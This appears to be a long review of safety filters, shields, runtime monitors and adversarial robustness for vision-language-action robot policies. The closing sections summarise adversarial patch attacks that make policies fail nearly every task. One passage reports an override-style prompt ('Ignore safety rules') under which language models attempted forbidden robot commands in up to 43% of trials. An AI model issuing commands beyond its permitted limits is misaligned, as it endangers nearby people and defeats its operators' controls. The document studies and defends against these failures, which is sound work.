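At the start of a task, a vision-language model separate from the policy receives the instruction and a picture of the scene. It returns the name of the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts free-text descriptions, then draws a box around that object in the image. The software uses depth readings from two viewpoints to convert the pixels inside the box into points in space. It discards stray points, including the 20% farthest from the center, and keeps the largest cluster.

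AEGIS encloses that cluster in the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and surrounds the gripper with a second ellipsoid of fixed size. It measures the gap using an imaginary flat sheet that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. The function h is the distance from this sheet to the carton's ellipsoid, and if it is positive, the sheet separates the two ellipsoids. The quadratic program adjusts the sheet's tilt together with the robot's action, because a badly tilted sheet would make the gap look smaller than it is and restrict the arm unnecessarily.

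Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the vision-language model picks the right object and the ellipsoids representing the gripper and the obstacle fully enclose them. The theorem covers only the gripper and that one obstacle, not the forearm or the second-most-dangerous object on the table.

### SafeLIBERO and the first results

The arm rarely bumps into anything in the original LIBERO benchmark, so Hu and colleagues built a harder version called SafeLIBERO. They took four tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites and added an obstacle, such as a moka pot, wine bottle, milk carton or book. At Level I, the obstacle stands close to the object the robot has to pick up. At Level II, it stands farther away but blocks the arm's path. This makes 32 scenarios, each with 50 randomized episodes, for a total of 1,600. An episode counts as collision-free only if the obstacle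 never moves.

The base policy was π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence. It avoided collisions in 18.69% of episodes on its own and in 77.85% with AEGIS. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a different architecture, avoided them in 15.13% without a filter. These tests locked the gripper's orientation. In the revised paper, where the gripper can also rotate, both rates for π0.5 are lower, at 17.1% alone and 68.9% with AEGIS.

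An independent test supports the lower figure. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran the public AEGIS code on all 32 scenarios, using a different model to name the obstacle, and it avoided collisions in 69% of episodes. The baseline performs so poorly partly because SafeLIBERO deliberately puts an obstacle where the policy is likely to hit it, so the improvement would probably be smaller on an ordinary table. AEGIS also falls well short of the collision-free operation that the theorem guarantees. Hu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to perception errors and to parts of the arm outside the ellipsoid.

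The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds on average, under 2% of the total computing time per step. That figure excludes naming and locating the obstacle, which AEGIS does only once per episode. On a laptop, Agarwal measured about 1.1 seconds for a similar naming model and nearly half a second for the detector. That delay is tolerable before the arm starts moving but too long to repeat 20 times a second, so AEGIS cannot track a moving obstacle.

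### Moving obstacles and the rest of the arm

Later work in 2026 dealt with both the unguarded forearm and the moving obstacle. Agarwal guards more of the arm and tracks one moving hazard. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the policy to tell the target from the obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. All three papers filter π0.5's actions and test on versions of SafeLIBERO.

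The table shows the share of simulated episodes without a collision. The tests use different scenes and definitions of a collision, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Filter | Parts guarded | Obstacles | π0.5 alone | With the filter | AEGIS in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist and forearm | Mostly moving | 34% | 73% | 64% |
| Park and colleagues | Gripper | Moving | 24% | 73% | 29% (an imitation of AEGIS) |
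| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | Static | 23% | 91% | 73% |

Agarwal keeps the perception steps of AEGIS but covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same quadratic program. With everything else held fixed, extending coverage from the gripper alone to all three parts reduced collisions with static obstacles from 31% to 25%. The elbow and upper arm still have no protection.

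The filter follows a moving hazard using optical flow, which tracks patches of pixels from one image to the next and takes little compute. Every fifth step, it shifts the ellipsoid to the hazard's new position without running the detector again. In the test where the hazard moved farthest, 30 cm at 5 cm per second, the arm collided in 22% of episodes. A version with the ellipsoid frozen at its starting position collided in 30%, although it also used a different description to find the hazard. The rate was 18% when the filter had the hazard's true shape and position from the simulator, so tracking closed much of the gap between the frozen version and this one.

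Agarwal also ran the filter on a small physical arm while someone carried a bottle or a box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The sample is small, but the difference is in the same direction as in simulation. The quadratic program has no term for the hazard's speed and treats the hazard as stationary between updates. Partly for this reason, Agarwal presents the drop in collisions as a measurement and doesn't claim a guarantee for the working system.

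### Finding the target in the policy's own attention

Any filter of this kind must distinguish obstacles from the object the robot is supposed to touch, or the arm could never pick anything up. Park and colleagues looked for this information in the policy's attention heads, the parts of a transformer network that set how much each piece of the input influences the result. After running π0.5 on only four episodes, they found that one head in the twelfth layer consistently focused on the object the arm was about to grasp or the place where the arm was about to put it down.

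Reading that head takes only 0.8 milliseconds because the policy already computes almost everything needed. The filter adds up the attention on each object over several recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly highest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If the scores are close, it treats the target as an obstacle too until the signal becomes clearer. A segmentation model, which outlines each object in the image, tracks where everything is. The procedure takes 49 milliseconds per step on a powerful workstation, just under the 50 available at 20 updates a second.

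For the test, Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle crosses the scene in 1.5 seconds. Their comparison system imitates AEGIS by using the simulator's exact information to place one ellipsoid at the start, which then never moves. Against moving obstacles, this system did little better than no filter. On the two static levels, however, it had collisions in about 21% of episodes, compared with 27% for the attention-based filter. Attention is less reliable than perfect information about the scene, but the filter can use it at every step.

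### A barrier for the whole room

Fitting one ellipsoid to each object works poorly in clutter and wastes space around hollow or curved shapes. Wilkinson and colleagues, a group at Caltech that includes Aaron Ames, instead use depth sensors to divide the space around the robot into small cells and mark each one as free or occupied. They then solve Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution, h, is zero on every obstacle surface and curves downward everywhere else.

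One dimension is enough to see why this works. Between two walls at s = 0 and s = L, the equation is d²h/ds² = −c for some positive constant c, and its solution is

h(s) = (c/2)s(L − s)

This is an arch that is zero at both walls, positive between them and highest in the middle. In three dimensions, the result is also a smooth function that is positive in free space and zero at the surfaces, whatever their shape. A single calculation therefore produces a barrier for every obstacle on the map. The computer keeps solving the equation as the map changes, so h also reflects the movement of obstacles.

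The filter applies the CBF condition at hundreds of points on the surface of the arm. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points so that the parts of the arm between them don't collide with anything either. When the robot picks up an object, the filter adds points around it. In SafeLIBERO, many obstacles stand in the path of the held object, and without the extra points the share of collision-free episodes fell from 91% to 77%.

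Speed was the main obstacle to using this on a real robot. With 1 cm cells throughout the workspace, an update took about a quarter of a second. Wilkinson and colleagues used 3 cm cells for most of the space and 1 cm cells only around the task, which cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds. On a Franka arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, the filter ran 150 times a second. They had trained the policy on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none with obstacles. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the robot finished the task twice while h stayed positive for every part of the arm.

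A positive h shows only that the arm avoided the obstacles on the filter's own map, because the filter computes h from that map. An object missing from the map would not have lowered h. The guarantee from Wilkinson and colleagues also assumes that the sensors never underestimate the space that obstacles occupy and that the arm's controller closely follows the velocities it receives. Within those limits, this is the strongest result so far for CBF filters on VLAs, because it covers the whole arm and the team ran the filter around a moving person.

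### Reshaping every action

Methods other than CBF filters can also enforce limits written as formulas. Seven months before AEGIS, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) attached a layer called ATACOM to two robot foundation models in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*. An engineer writes each limit as g(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state and g could be minus the distance to an obstacle. For each limit, ATACOM adds a quantity called the slack, which represents the room left. The combinations of state and slack for which g(s) plus the slack equals zero form a surface called the constraint manifold. As long as the robot moves along this surface, the slack can't become negative and the limit holds.

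The layer calculates the safe action as a sum:

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s)a_VLA

The matrix B(s) converts the policy's action into motion along the surface. The drift term cancels changes that would happen without any command, and the error term brings the robot back if a disturbance pushes it over a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) proves that the system converges to the surface when it starts nearby and that disturbances cause only bounded violations.

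In practice, a CBF filter leaves an action unchanged if it is already safe, while ATACOM passes every action, including safe ones, through B(s), which changes with the robot's position. ATACOM has the advantage of not having to solve an optimization problem. Both methods need a model of the robot, a measurement of its state and a smooth formula for each limit. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead applies constraints during flow matching, before the chunk is complete.

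Tölle and colleagues trained π0 on about 300 demonstrations of a real Franka arm picking up fruit and balls. The policy produced 15 actions per second, and the layer adjusted them 60 times per second. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, every trajectory in the tests was safe. The researchers drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves to make sure they were reliable, so the result shows that the layer works when the geometry is right. AEGIS's results look worse, but it had to find the geometry on its own.

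### A guarantee that leaves out the policy

The policy appears in the quadratic program only as u_VLA, and the proof relies only on h, the model of the robot and the corrected command. The filter replaces any action that breaks the condition, so, as with a speed cap, the cause of a bad command doesn't matter. A company could replace its VLA every month and keep the same proof. This is the central argument for the method, and it is strong because nobody can currently prove much about the behavior of a network with billions of parameters.

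The alternative is to train the policy to be safe. Tölle and colleagues object that more demonstrations help a policy imitate its demonstrators more closely but never rule out a dangerous action. Some demonstrations, such as those of a heavy industrial robot working among people, would also be too risky to record. Reinforcement learning can penalize collisions, but Hu and colleagues point out that the policy can trade the penalty against finishing its task, and that retraining is expensive.

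An air-hockey experiment supports this view. Tölle and colleagues trained the foundation model Octo on examples from an expert that respected every limit, including the one against hitting the table with the arm. They tested it in simulation for 500 episodes at each of several stages of training. The model got better at scoring but kept breaking the limits badly. With ATACOM attached, it stayed within them at every stage and scored about as often.

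Evidence also suggests that one filter can help policies trained in different ways. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that uses an exact simulator to predict what will happen before the robot acts. This filter isn't a CBF, but it also sits outside the policy. Across eight policy-benchmark pairs, with policies including π0.5, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, it raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The benefit depended on the policy and the task, as one would expect, since a policy that rarely collides leaves less to correct.

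The argument doesn't cover cases where the quadratic program has no solution. Park and colleagues stop the arm in those cases, but stopping may not be enough if the obstacle is still moving toward it. Agarwal lets the policy's original action through and logs the event, so the robot loses its protection in some of the most difficult situations. That is acceptable in an experiment that measures how often the problem occurs, but a robot near people would need a tested fallback.

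The guarantee is also only as independent of the policy as the list of obstacles is. The attention-based filter takes its target from the policy's internals, so if the policy focuses on the wrong object, that object can lose its protection. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this by taking the target from the task description and removing it from the map, but then whoever gives the instruction chooses which object goes unprotected. If someone tells the robot to pick up a wine glass, the glass no longer counts as an obstacle, and the barrier can't prevent the gripper from crushing it.

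## The case for verified shields and runtime monitors

A CBF filter needs a fallback when it has no safe correction left. Engineers can also start with the fallback, prove that it works, and design the system to switch to it while it can still prevent an accident. The proof then has to cover only the fallback and the switch.

### Handing over while there is room to brake

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. An untrusted controller does the job well, a simple trusted one keeps the system safe, and a switch selects between them. The Boeing 777, for example, pairs a sophisticated flight controller with an older one based on the 747's. The switch has to hand control to the trusted controller before the system leaves the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which that controller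 can still prevent an accident.

Suppose a wheeled robot drives toward a wall at speed v, and the wall is a distance d away. The trusted controller does nothing but brake, at a rate b, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The switch checks the robot only every T seconds, and in between the VLA may speed up at a rate of up to a. The VLA can therefore keep control only if

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

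The first two terms are the distance the robot can cover before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. At 1 m/s, with a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ten checks a second, the switch must hand over at 41 cm. Braking at once takes only 25 cm, but a switch that waited until 25 cm could act too late, because the robot could pass that point between checks.

A CBF filter slows the robot gradually, while Simplex lets the VLA act freely until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. This makes the intervention more abrupt but leaves only one simple behavior to verify. The two methods share some mathematics. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use barrier functions to find Simplex's recoverable region.

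Simple fallback motions can make a VLA nearly as safe as a more complex filter does. The simulator-based filter in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* compares 16 candidate actions from the policy and two fallback motions, which lift the gripper straight up or up and away from the nearest object. With π0.5, a version that tried only the fallbacks when the policy's first choice looked unsafe came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate on two LIBERO suites. It still needed the exact simulator to decide when to intervene.

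### Computing a shield from a written rule

Someone has to work out the recoverable region, which is easy for a robot facing a wall and much harder for one in a busy room. A shield is a safety filter that software can compute from a formal rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2015. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

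The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the robot and the person are never in the same cell". Software turns the rule into a safety automaton, which tracks the past events that matter to the rule. This rule needs only two states, "no collision yet" and "collision". A rule such as "never pour before a cup is in place" needs another state to record whether the cup is there.

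The engineer also supplies a simplified model of the surroundings that lists what can follow each action. Together, the automaton and the model define a game in which the robot chooses an action and the surroundings respond. The robot wins if it stays safe forever, and the winning region is the set of all states from which it can win however the surroundings respond.

Take a floor with six cells, where C and D form a dead-end corridor:

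| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | F | wall | wall |

The robot moves to a neighboring cell or stays put, and then a person does the same. When the robot's turn comes, there are 30 possible states in which the two are in different cells. The software works backward from collisions. If the robot is in D and the person is in C, the robot can't avoid a collision. If the person is in B and the robot is in C or D, the person can force that position, so the software rules out these states too. The same reasoning rules out the states with the robot in C or D and the person in A or F, and finally the state with the robot in D and the person in E. No other states are ruled out, so 22 of the 30 remain in the winning region.

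The shield allows an action only if every possible response leaves the game in that region. Suppose the robot is in B and the person is in E. Moving to C would put them three steps apart, but the shield blocks the move because the person could then walk to A and trap the robot. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), any strategy that obeys a shield is safe if it starts in a winning state, so the guarantee also covers a VLA's strategy.

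A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterward. Replacement suits a VLA better, since a VLA outputs joint angles rather than picking from a list.

The example also shows how cautious a shield can be. The robot may never enter the corridor, because the model allows for a person who is trying to cause a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead gives each outcome a probability, so a shield can allow actions with a relatively low risk. The guarantee then depends on those probabilities being right. Another problem is the number of arrangements the model has to cover, which is 100 million for one robot and three people on a ten-by-ten grid.

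### Reachability for continuous motion

Robot arms don't move from cell to cell. Reachability analysis asks the same question about continuous positions and speeds. The engineer defines a margin ℓ(s) that is negative when the robot has already failed, such as its distance from an obstacle. If action a takes the robot from state s to state f(s, a), the value of s is

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

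V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. For the braking robot, the best action is to brake fully, so V = d − v²/(2b), which reaches zero at the edge of the recoverable region. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) explains that engineers can add an opponent who chooses the worst disturbance, which turns the problem into a game like the one on the grid.

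The traditional method stores V in a table. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* that this method doesn't scale beyond a few dimensions. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint. With 50 values per dimension, the table would need about 6 × 10²³ entries, not counting any objects in the room. Engineers can either shrink the part they have to verify, or learn an approximation of V and give up the proof.

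### FEARL's small safety module

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) shrink the part that needs verification. Their system, FEARL, splits the policy into a large Controller and a small Safety module. The Controller, which can be a VLA, reads the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The Safety module combines these with readings from simple sensors and chooses the action. In the indoor navigation task, the readings are 11 laser (lidar) distance measurements across the 180 degrees in front of the robot, and the actions are turn left, turn right and go forward.

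The Safety module has only two layers of 32 units, so verification software can analyze it. Five rules define which actions are unsafe near obstacles. For example, moving forward is unsafe when the middle rays measure 20 cm or less. The software searches for regions of the input space where the module follows the rules whatever the Controller outputs, so a hallucination or a successful attack on the VLA can't make the module break a rule there. With SmolVLA as the Controller, the software certified 91.2% of the input space in about 45 minutes. In the remaining space, a shield checks each action while the robot is running and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

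With the shield on, the simulated robots never broke a rule. Without it, the SmolVLA version broke one in 2.7% of episodes. However, the shield also lowered that version's task success from 80.1% to 68.2%. Corsi and colleagues then tested a wheeled Stretch robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 meters. With the shield on, it had no collisions in 18 episodes, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it, and it reached its goal 61.1% of the time either way. At one point the tracking system gave the wrong position, and the robot got lost but still avoided obstacles. This is good evidence that the shield helped, although zero collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of about 15%. The physical robot also used a language model and position tracking instead of a VLA with camera images.

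The proof covers only the rules, and a robot could follow them and still hit something. Each rule applies only when a group of neighboring rays all measure 20 cm or less, so a table leg that blocks a single ray doesn't trigger any of them. On the physical robot, the software records three meters of free space when a ray returns no valid reading, which could happen with a glass door. The software also averages several scans taken at about ten per second, which delays its response to someone who steps in front of the robot.

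The certificate is also statistical. In the simulated tasks, it gives 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified space is wrong. Because that percentage is a share of possible sensor readings, not of operating time, a robot that spends all day in one awkward doorway could encounter the bad readings much more often.

### Predicting spills from camera images

Some failures, such as candy spilling out of a bag, are hard to define with a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how an action will change it. They then used examples to train a classifier that recognizes spills from the latent state. In the reachability equation, the classifier replaces ℓ, the world model replaces f,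 and reinforcement learning approximates V. When V for the next predicted state falls too low, a learned safety policy takes over. The structure resembles Simplex, but nobody has verified the safety policy or the switch to it.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled candy. To test the filter, they also trained a bad policy to lift an open bag of Skittles by the closed end. This policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs on its own but in only 4 with the filter, and three of those 4 spilled a single Skittle. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colors. It failed on two kinds of M&M's with stiffer bags, probably because the world model had never learned how such bags move. The researchers say their implementation lacks formal assurances.

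*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that compression can map a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent state, and the filter then has to make the same decision for both.

World models can also be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats disagreement among several predictions as a warning that the model is in an unfamiliar situation. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested it on a simulated car that crossed a slippery patch and went 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. The predictions agreed but were all wrong, so the car crashed.

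Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the sensors then show. As the error grows, it assumes a worse outcome and intervenes earlier. They replayed recorded motions on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When they fed the world model old camera images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs did. Their filter can respond only after an error occurs, and they claim no formal safety guarantee.

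Recognizing danger may also be easier than choosing a safe action. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* tested learned critics, networks that predict whether an action will break a safety rule. Given one dangerous case and one safe case, the best critic rated the dangerous one riskier about 86% of the time. When the critics compared a safe and an unsafe action in the same situation, they were right only 55 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A critic that never saw the action detected danger just as well. The critics had few training examples in which some actions were safe and others weren't, so better data might help. For now, the result favors using a learned model to trigger a fixed fallback rather than to choose between the policy's actions.

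### Watching the policy for signs of failure

A runtime monitor can raise an alarm without finding a better action. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to turn a VLA's internal features into a failure score, and *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify the moment when a failure begins. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure and looks for internal features unlike those in the training data and for successive action chunks that differ where they overlap. Other monitors inspect the camera images, so they belong to perception-side defense.

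All of these need an alarm threshold. SAFE sets it by conformal prediction, which records the scores from successful runs and chooses a threshold that only a small share α of such runs would cross. The false-alarm rate on new successful runs is then at most α, provided they resemble the earlier ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that engineers can't calibrate on tasks they haven't seen, and a general-purpose robot will keep getting new ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

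Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit both errors with a monitor called VLA-TuG, described in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. It learns from the part of each recording before the failure, so that it responds to early signs rather than to an object already on the floor. The table gives the percentage of failures that each monitor caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at best.

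| Monitor | LIBERO, familiar tasks | LIBERO, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 75.1 | 47.9 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| SAFE (LSTM version) | 75.5 | 34.9 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| FailureSpot | 61.9 | 36.2 | not tested | not tested |

On new tasks with a real robot, both monitors did only slightly better than chance, missing about three-quarters of failures or catching them too late.

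VLA-TuG met its promised error rates more often than older methods did, but not reliably. In 14 simulated experiments, a standard conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of cases on familiar tasks, depending on the target, and in at most 21% on new ones. VLA-TuG's limits on false alarms and misses held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of cases and the limit on misses in 57 to 90%. In 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, VLA-TuG set no threshold because the data couldn't support the requested rates, which is inconvenient but better than setting a threshold with a false guarantee.

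Even a monitor that meets its targets can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot fails at 5% of its tasks, and its monitor catches 70% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 15% of the successes. In 1,000 tasks it would raise 35 correct alarms and about 143 false ones, and operators might soon ignore it.

These monitors also predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will do harm. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, π0.5 completed 88.0% of one set of tasks, but only 70.5% of its episodes were free of safety violations such as pushing other objects or pressing too hard. A perfect predictor of task failure could miss many of those violations.

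### Limits on the commands a model may send

In some robots, a general-purpose language model issues commands such as "drive forward at 0.5 m/s". Software outside the model can check each command against an allowlist of permitted actions and a speed limit. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) built such a check for robots that use ROS 2, a common robotics software framework. The check blocked parameter changes and any speed above 1 m/s.

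Cardenas and colleagues gave four models from early 2026 prompts such as "Ignore safety rules" in 100 trials per model. GPT-5.2 attempted at least one forbidden command in 9% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 43%. The software check blocked every forbidden command. Telling GPT-5.2 the numerical limits reduced the share of trials with an attempt from 12% to 9%, so instructions helped, but the check was still needed to block the remaining attempts. The researchers call these limits "not formal safety certificates", since an allowed command at an allowed speed can still drive the robot into someone.

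*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader system that also monitors actions after approving them. Noticing that a permitted action has started to go wrong is much harder than checking a command against a list. In 1,000 simulated trials, the system stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions before they began but detected only 61.3% of violations that developed during execution.

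### When the floor is wet

Suppose the braking robot drives onto a wet floor, where it can slow down at only 1 m/s² instead of 2. The switch still hands over at 41 cm, as the proof requires, but the robot can hit the wall at almost 0.8 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it assumed a dry floor. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make this point about physical faults in general in *RSimplex*. A worn brake, for example, changes how the machine moves, so the original Simplex design may not work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* also identifies the method's main downside as its need for a model of which actions are unsafe.

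When the wrong assumption is a number, such as the braking rate, engineers can replace it with a worst-case measurement. Using the rate measured on the worst floor the robot will meet raises the handover distance from 41 to 71 cm. The robot can also monitor its braking and slow down if it falls short of the assumed rate. Testing the VLA without a proof has the same problem, because tests on a dry floor don't cover a wet one. A proof at least requires someone to write down the braking rate, so another engineer can question it.

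A missing rule is harder to deal with, because you can't discover by measuring the robot that its rules don't cover a glass too close to the edge of a table. Corsi and colleagues say FEARL's simple sensors can't capture that case. Some newer filters accept rules in everyday language, but a large model has to interpret them, and nobody can verify that model either.

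## The case for training policies on disturbed camera images

When a tracking system gave Corsi and colleagues' wheeled robot the wrong position, the robot avoided every obstacle but still got lost. A limit on the motors can slow or block a wrong motion, but it can't correct a robot arm's mistake about where a cup is. A policy that misreads the scene will fail at its task however well the limit works, and it will probably make the same mistake the next time it sees that scene. Because of failures like these, researchers who work on robot perception would rather change the policy so that it reads the scene correctly.

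Preventing a misreading also prevents the later mistakes it would have caused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RobustVLA* that when a policy learns only from recorded demonstrations, its errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step of a 100-step task. If it recovers immediately, it makes 0.1 mistakes per task on average. But if the first mistake moves the arm somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and every later step is wrong as a result, the average is about 5.

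Some perception-side defenses clean or check each image before the policy uses it. Others train the policy on disturbed images, so that it acts correctly even when the images it receives are disturbed. This training adds no delay while the robot is working, because it doesn't change the network's size or structure.

### A moved camera or a moved object

Many policies are fragile under even ordinary changes to a scene. Fei and colleagues tested ten models on their altered version of LIBERO. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of those models completed.

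| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Objects rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |

Some models are much less fragile than others, so this fragility is not an unavoidable result of using cameras. π0-FAST has the same vision-language backbone as π0, yet it completed four times as many tasks after the camera moved. The difference comes from how developers design or train these policies, so changing the design or training could reduce the fragility.

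When Fei and colleagues split the rearranged scenes into two groups, they found that extra objects on the table hardly affected several of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target object hurt them much more. This fits the other signs that the models had memorized where things usually are. A wrist camera seems to be the main protection against changes in lighting. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera completely, three models that also had a wrist camera still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks.

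Every model in the table lost about 45 points or more when the arm started from a different pose. Training a policy to see better may not help much here, because it doesn't teach the policy movements missing from its demonstrations.

### What a patch does to a policy

Adversarial patches do more damage than most of these ordinary changes. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, covered about 5% of the camera image with such a patch, and OpenVLA failed every task in all four LIBERO suites. A random-noise patch of the same size lowered its average success rate from about 75% to 53%, so hiding part of the scene explains only some of the harm.

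Models with two cameras did better, even with a patch in each view. Average success fell from 97% to 35% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 85% to 54% for π0, a flow-matching policy. Guo and colleagues had also found π0 more robust than OpenVLA and π0-FAST against 17 other disturbances. Together, these results made flow-matching policies seem naturally hard to fool.

In August 2026, Tae and Lee called this robustness "largely illusory" in *DRIFT*, because earlier attacks had ignored how these policies generate actions. A patch that took this into account, covering about 2% of the wrist camera's image, made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, while a random patch of the same size made it fail 3.7%. The newer π0.5 failed 99.3% of its tasks, though this needed a larger patch, covering about 8% of the image. Guo and colleagues' finding still holds for the disturbances they tested, which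 did not include adversarial patches.

In five episodes that Tae and Lee examined closely, π0 normally closed its gripper after about 46 steps, when it reached the bowl. With the patch in view, it closed the gripper after about four steps and then moved it around empty. The arm traveled 41 cm on average, farther than usual, but stayed at least about 19 cm from the object.

The task fails, but nobody is necessarily hurt, since an arm waving an empty gripper may be harmless at low speed. Still, the person standing next to it can't predict where it will go, and a robot that anyone can disable with a sticker isn't very useful.

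Printed patches also make real robot arms fail, though less often than in Tae and Lee's simulations, where failure was near total. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran five tasks on a PiPER tabletop arm, with 100 trials of each. Putting a printed patch in the scene cut average success from 71.6% to 23.0%, and success at stacking cubes from 66% to 14%.

### Teaching the encoder to disregard a patch

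Xu and colleagues proposed both an attack and a defense. The defense is a form of adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on examples designed to make it fail. It changes only the visual encoder, whose outputs are called features, and keeps the language backbone and the action decoder frozen.

The procedure starts with two copies of the encoder. One copy, E₀, is frozen and serves as the reference, while the other, E, is the one in training. At each step, the software takes a batch of ordinary robot images v and makes a second version of each with a patch δ on it, written v ⊕ δ. It then adjusts E to reduce this loss:

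L = α‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α)‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps E from changing its features for clean images. The second pulls E's features for the patched image toward the original encoder's features for the clean one. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.5, so both terms have equal weight.

Suppose an image has a single feature, with a value of 4 when the image is clean and 10 when it has a patch. Before training, the first term is zero, and the loss is half of 6², or 18. If training lowers the patched value to 5 and shifts the clean value to 4.2, the loss falls to 0.52. The encoder is then slightly less accurate on clean images but much more accurate on patched ones.

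The new encoder has to produce nearly the same features as the frozen reference because the rest of the policy learned to work with them. Without the reference, the loss would only pull clean and patched features toward each other, and the encoder could reduce that loss to zero by giving every image the same features, leaving the robot unable to tell images apart. Xu and colleagues also keep changing the patch over the 50,000 training steps so that the encoder doesn't just learn to recognize one pattern.

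The table shows OpenVLA's success rates with the patch in view, before and after this training. The last column gives the trained model's success rate without a patch.

| LIBERO suite | Patch, before training | Patch, after training | No patch, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of objects | 0% | 60.6% | 82.1% |
| Different objects | 0% | 41.4% | 82.7% |
| Different goals | 0% | 26.1% | 77.2% |
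| Several steps | 0% | 8.8% | 51.0% |

An average success rate of 34% is a large improvement, but a robot that fails two-thirds of its tasks is still unreliable. The longest tasks improved least, probably because small errors have more time to build up. The training also helped against patches from two older attacks by another group, raising average success from under 3% against each to 22% against one and 39% against the other.

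The loss also causes a problem when the patch hides something important, such as the cup, because the second term still rewards the encoder for producing the features of a cup that the camera can't see. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the encoder worse. A motion planner that relied on those features might use a guess as if it were an observation.

### Training where the policy looks

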